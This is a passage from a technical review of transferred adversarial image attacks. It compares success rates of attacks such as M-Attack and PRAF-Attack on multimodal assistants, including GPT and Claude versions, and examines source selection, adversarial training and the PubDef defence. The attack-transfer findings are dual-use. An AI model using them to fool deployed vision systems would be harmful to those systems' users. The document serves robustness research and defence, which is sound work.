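| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

All five newer systems resist both attacks better than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4's advantage is smaller against the stronger one. The older M-Attack succeeded nearly 11 times as often on GPT-4o as on GPT-5.4, while the newer PRAF-Attack succeeded 3 times as often. PRAF-Attack succeeded about eight times as often as M-Attack on GPT-5.4, which might have seemed practically safe if tested only with M-Attack. It is unknown whether better image recognition explains the remaining gap, because the systems may also differ in their image encoders and in any defences their makers have added. Newer versions aren't always more resistant, since both attacks succeeded more often on Claude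 4.7 than on Claude 4.6.

More sources don't always bring steady gains. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of shopping agents, single sources fooled GPT-4o 13% and 16% of the time and the two together 41%, but adding a third and a fourth raised this only to 45%. The logarithmic law would predict equal gains from one to two sources and from two to four. The likely reason is that the sources all exploit weaknesses of CLIP-like encoders. In a preliminary check, the attack succeeded on 82% of images with a CLIP encoder but on only 39% with InternViT, which is not a CLIP model. (The paper presents both sets of numbers as rounded and merely descriptive.)

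Attack methods are still improving. According to *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), earlier attacks on multimodal models use only the source model's final layer, so they overfit to that model and transfer poorly.

### Choosing sources for a robustness test

A transfer rate from one source is an optimistic estimate of a target's vulnerability, because an attacker can use the same source or look for a better one. The highest rate over all available sources is therefore at least as high as the rate from the source the tester picked.

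Testing with a single source can hide differences in vulnerability between targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, ViT-B/16 and EfficientNetV2-L have almost the same clean accuracy, and both are 60.35% accurate under attack from the standard MobileNetV2. But their lowest accuracies across all eight sources are 29.7% for ViT-B/16 and 38.9% for EfficientNetV2-L.

No single type of source was the most damaging for every target. The adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 did the most damage to five of the eight standard targets, but for DenseNet-201 and EfficientNet-B7, the most damaging source was a small standard network from the target's own family. A sensible test therefore includes both sources that transfer widely and models from the target's family. Disclosing whether a model is defended also matters, because attackers do better when they use defended sources against defended targets. In the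 game-theoretic analysis by Fenaux and colleagues, this disclosure increased the attacker's success in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, though never by more than about one percentage point.

Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that no test can cover every possible source and attack, so a tester should pick some sources similar to the target and some dissimilar to it. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs the same images through two networks, compares which images produce similar internal activity in each, and gives a score from 0 to 1. They suggest using more than two sources, and preferably at least five, with some scoring above about 0.55 and others below about 0.35.

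The proposal includes no experiments, and its measure of similarity is questionable. Klause and Bunzel used the same measure, and their highest score between different networks was 0.57, so the proposal's upper threshold would exclude most networks of another design. Similarity also didn't consistently predict transfer in their study. In the study by Mao and colleagues, pretraining the source made the commercial services more likely to repeat its particular mistake but less likely to make any mistake at all, so it's also hard to say whether the source had become more similar to them.

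Measuring transfer between networks, as Hwang and colleagues do with their similarity score, shows more directly which sources behave differently. It also takes more work, because the tester has to attack every candidate before choosing among them.

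## Is it accuracy itself that protects, or what comes with it?

It isn't clear that clean accuracy by itself protects a network from transferred adversarial examples. In the comparisons so far, the more accurate networks also differed in size, architecture, training data, augmentation or image resolution, and each of these can change the transfer rate even if accuracy has no effect. Adversarial training usually lowers a network's clean accuracy, yet attacks from ordinary source models fool adversarially trained networks much less often.

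### How other differences can imitate an effect of accuracy

In the linear approximation, a transfer attack succeeds when ε cos θ is greater than r, the target's minimum perturbation. Suppose the source is a ResNet-50, the budget ε is 5, and r is 1 for every target. An older convolutional network that resembles the source might have a cosine of 0.3, so the attack succeeds (5 × 0.3 = 1.5). A newer transformer might have a cosine of 0.1, so the attack fails (5 × 0.1 = 0.5). If the transformer is also more accurate, accuracy will look protective in a plot of errors against accuracy, even though only the difference in cosine changed the outcome.

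Training data can have a similar effect. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K usually raises accuracy, and it may also teach a network features that a source trained on standard ImageNet lacks. That would lower the cosine with this source, but perhaps not with a source that had the same pretraining. Randomly altering the training images (augmentation) can also change which features a network relies on.

Networks that take larger input images are often more accurate, and they can look safer than they are because resizing weakens adversarial images. When Mądry and colleagues made small networks wider and kept the training method the same, adversarial examples transferred less between them. Wider networks can also be more accurate, so comparing networks of different widths mixes the effect of width with the effect of accuracy.

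### RobustART: 49 architectures with nearly equal training

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) removed most of the differences in training by training 49 architectures on standard ImageNet for 100 passes through the data, with the same augmentation and batch size. The one large difference left was the optimiser, the rule that updates a network's parameters. Convolutional networks used SGD, while transformers and MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) used AdamW with a much smaller learning rate, because SGD fails on them. This difference could matter, since switching a MobileNetV3 from SGD to AdamW raised its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%, and the share of its correct answers that survived PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%.

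The same training recipe also doesn't suit every architecture equally well. With the shared recipe, ResNet-50 reached 76.3% clean accuracy and ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7%. ViT-B/16 reached 75.1% with a recipe designed for transformers.

Tang and colleagues tested transfer with one-step FGSM at budgets of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. The architectures fell into three groups: ordinary convolutional networks, lightweight ones such as MobileNet, and non-convolutional networks. In most cases, a network resisted examples from the other groups better than examples from its own. This suggests that architecture matters even when training is nearly equal, whereas Hwang and colleagues couldn't separate the two in their 69 networks. But the result covers only a one-step attack, and Tang and colleagues did not relate transfer to clean accuracy.

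Swin was an exception to the grouping, resisting examples from all other model families better than the plain ViTs did. In ARES-Bench, by contrast, ViTs were generally the most resistant, but some of them had extra pretraining. The attacks also differed, but the reversal is a reason to suspect that the ViTs' lead in ARES-Bench came partly from their training.

In the white-box results, accuracy and robustness were only loosely linked among networks with nearly equal training. None of the five most accurate networks was among the five most robust to AutoAttack. WideResNet-101-2 kept 36.6% of its correct answers under PGD at 0.5/255, while RepVGG-B3, another convolutional network of almost the same size and clean accuracy, kept 23.7%.

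Tang and colleagues also changed training techniques one at a time while keeping the architecture fixed. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made networks less robust to the combined attacks, and augmentation usually did too. Label smoothing, which replaces fully certain training labels with slightly less certain ones, usually made them more robust. When Tang and colleagues varied only the input size of networks cut from a larger one, larger inputs made the networks less robust.

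The next table shows some changes with exact reported figures. The last column is the share of correct answers that stayed correct under every attack in the set at the smallest budgets. In "half adversarial training", half of the training images are adversarial examples.

| Network | Change in training | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | shared recipe to transformer recipe | 66.7% to 75.1% | 22.3% to 18.7% |
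| ViT-B/16, shared recipe | half adversarial training | 66.7% to 70.0% | 22.3% to 51.7% |
| ViT-B/16, transformer recipe | half adversarial training | 75.1% to 74.7% | 18.7% to 75.8% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16, shared recipe | half adversarial training | 62.6% to 68.3% | 19.9% to 32.4% |

The transformer recipe added 8.5 points of accuracy and made ViT-B/16 slightly less robust. Half adversarial training added 3.3 points and more than doubled the share of images that survived attack. So a more accurate version of the same architecture can be more or less robust, depending on how it gained the accuracy. However, these scores depend mostly on white-box attacks, and making the target's gradients less useful to an attacker may not stop transferred examples.

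### The same network at different accuracies

A more direct test would keep the architecture and training method fixed and vary the target's accuracy by changing the training time, the amount of data or the share of wrong labels. None of the studies described so far did this, and a short search found none elsewhere, though it could easily have missed one.

A few experiments come close to isolating the effect of accuracy. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) saved a network at several points during one adversarial training run and tested adversarial examples from the earlier versions on the later one. The examples were still partly effective, but only the source's training time varied, while the target stayed the same. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) trained a classifier of handwritten digits for 1, 10 and 30 passes through the data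 and compared which digits were easy to attack in each case, but did not test transfer between the versions.

### Adversarial training: less accuracy, more resistance

Adversarial training can greatly change a model's accuracy without changing its architecture. In RobustART, training only on adversarial examples lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8% and ViT-B/16's from 66.6% to 60.1%.

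Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested how well such networks resist transferred examples. The figures here come from a later version of the paper, which cites work from 2025. They crafted most of the examples on a WideResNet-50-2 with standard training, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255. LGV was the strongest of their pure transfer attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50:

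| Target | Training | Approximate clean accuracy | AutoAttack success (white-box) | LGV success (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 76% | not listed | 90.1% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 51% | 50.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 62% | 43.8% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | adversarial | 67% | 42.9% | 2.6% |
| Swin-B | adversarial, newer recipe | 77% | 27.1% | 0.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | adversarial, newer recipe | 78% | 28.0% | 0.9% |
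| ConvNeXt-L | adversarial, newer recipe | 79% | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| Swin-L | adversarial, newer recipe | 80% | 26.0% | 1.0% |

The clean accuracies of the adversarially trained networks are estimates. If AutoAttack's success rate counts only images that the network classified correctly beforehand, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy under AutoAttack}}{1 - \text{AutoAttack success rate}}$$

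For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, this gives 34.96% ÷ (1 − 0.4384) = 62.3%. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) lists 63.0% for what appears to be the same network, so the estimates are probably close.

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 is about 25 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, but LGV fools it about one fortieth as often. The gap remains large at four times the perturbation budget (apparently 16/255), where LGV fooled the ordinary model 99.7% of the time and the adversarially trained one 15.2% of the time.

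Accuracy also doesn't predict which of the three adversarially trained ResNets is most resistant. ResNet-18 is the least accurate but had the lowest error rate of the three under all ten transfer attacks that send no queries to the target. Its error rate was never more than one percentage point below ResNet-50's, so this is only weak evidence that accuracy makes a network more vulnerable. The four networks at the bottom of the table are more accurate and more resistant than the ResNets. But their makers also used newer architectures, heavier augmentation, extra pretraining and averaged parameters, so we can't attribute the resistance to accuracy.

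One defence recovers clean accuracy by mixing the outputs of an adversarially trained network and a standard one. It ranked second on RobustBench against AutoAttack, but at least six of the transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the standard component shares weaknesses with the standard source models.

The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the source model. In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained targets did better than standard ones against standard sources. Against adversarially trained sources, they averaged 13.2% accuracy, half the standard targets' 26.6%. The standard targets kept about a third of their correct answers against these sources, and the adversarially trained targets would have kept the same share only if their clean accuracy were about 39%. They were trained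 with a budget of 2/255, and a larger one might have made them more robust.

### PubDef: resistance at a small cost in accuracy

Ordinary adversarial training repeatedly attacks the network being trained, so the network learns to withstand white-box attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues aimed only to defend against an attacker who can download public models but can't train a new one or send the target many queries. Their method, PubDef, crafts adversarial examples on a few public models and mixes them with clean images during training. The examples don't depend on the network being trained, so the defender can make them all in advance.

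For ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50 against three public models: one with standard training, one with adversarial training and one trained to handle corruptions such as blur and noise. They then tested it with 11 attacks on each of 24 public models. The table gives accuracy under whichever of the 264 combinations did the most damage, and the last column is that accuracy divided by clean accuracy:

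| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst transfer attack | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 81.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 68.8% | 32.8% | 48% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% | 67% |
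| ImageNet | standard | 80.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 63.0% | 36.2% | 57% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 80% |

The zeros call for some caution, because an undefended network's accuracy would also fall to zero if one of the 24 sources were the same network or a near copy. The comparison between the two defences doesn't have this problem. On ImageNet both are ResNet-50s, and the one trained with PubDef is 15.6 points more accurate and also keeps more of its accuracy under attack. The training method explains both differences, so this comparison doesn't show that accuracy itself protects.

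PubDef also resisted attacks it was not trained on. Its ImageNet accuracy was 70.6% under the worst attack used in training and 63.0% under the worst of all 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.6%, and attacks built on four public models at once did no better than attacks built on the best single source model. The choice of training sources mattered more than their number. Using 8, 12 or 24 sources instead of four raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

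A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Its minimum perturbations must therefore be smaller than the budget on almost every image, so r can't explain its resistance. The protection must come from direction, because the perturbations that fool public models point away from the ones that would fool PubDef. An attacker who can find those directions gets around the defence. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough money could train a private source model, for example on images labelled by the target.

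### Do defended systems share weaknesses?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argued in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) that defences of the same kind share weaknesses, so breaking one may expose the rest. (The first author is not the Wang of the benchmark of more than a hundred attacks.) They tested adversarially trained classifiers, purifiers and systems that answer questions about images. A purifier processes an image before classification to remove perturbations, for example by blurring it, compressing it or passing it through an image-generating model.

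The evidence that adversarial examples transfer between the adversarially trained classifiers is weak. At a budget of 4/255, PGD examples from one of four such networks fooled the other three only 5.8% of the time on average. White-box attacks on the same networks succeeded between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time, so transferred examples succeeded about a fifth as often. This indicates some shared sensitivity but little vulnerability to transferred attacks.

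The researchers also base their argument on results at a larger perturbation budget, where adversarial examples transfer more often between defended classifiers. But at 16/255, examples from an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the standard versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B 72.8% of the time on average, twice the 36.4% rate for the adversarially trained versions.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues crafted adversarial examples through one purifier and tested them on eight others and with no purifier. The headline figure of 80.4% is the average across these tests, and it falls to 79.5% without the no-purifier test. The same ResNet-50 classified the images in every case, and the attacker had full access to it, so only the purifier was unknown. The result shows that changing the purifier offers little protection if the attacker knows the classifier, but it doesn't show that two complete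 systems with different classifiers would fail together.

They answer that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. Examples crafted through a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure, a stronger purifier, 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for examples crafted through an image-generating purifier similar to DiffPure. This is a fair point about the purifiers, which do seem to leave some of the same perturbations intact, but the results don't show what would happen with a different classifier.

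The question-answering systems provide the clearest case of sharing. Adversarial examples made with FARE, a robust version of the CLIP image encoder, caused errors in 11.6% of cases on a system that uses SimCLIP, another robust version. A white-box attack on SimCLIP caused errors in 12.8%. But the two encoders have the same architecture and the two systems use the same language model, so this may be another case of transfer between near copies.

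Other studies support a more limited version of the claim. Djilani and colleagues found that input gradients align better between adversarially trained networks than between standard ones, even across architectures. Switching to an adversarially trained source raised the success of one attack on Swin-L from 0.5% to 8.2%. Adversarially trained networks therefore share weaknesses, but most attacks between them still fail at small budgets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also didn't test transfer between different kinds of defence, so their results can't show how much the shared weaknesses depend on the networks using the same kind.

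### Neither necessary nor sufficient

High clean accuracy isn't necessary for resistance to transferred examples, at least from standard sources. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 misclassifies about half of ordinary images, but at 4/255 LGV causes errors on only 2.3% of the images it classifies correctly. Accuracy isn't sufficient either, since the same attack succeeds nine times out of ten against a much more accurate ResNet-50. PubDef shows that a network can be both accurate and resistant, losing less than two points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, provided the attacker uses public models.

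This doesn't rule out an effect of accuracy. If ten extra points of clean accuracy lowered the transfer rate by five points, that would be useful when choosing between two ordinary networks, but it would be too small to notice next to a fall from 90% to 3%.

We don't know the size of any such effect, or even its direction, because higher accuracy could raise both r and cos θ. The experiments with defences change both quantities by other means, so they can't show which would matter more if accuracy rose.
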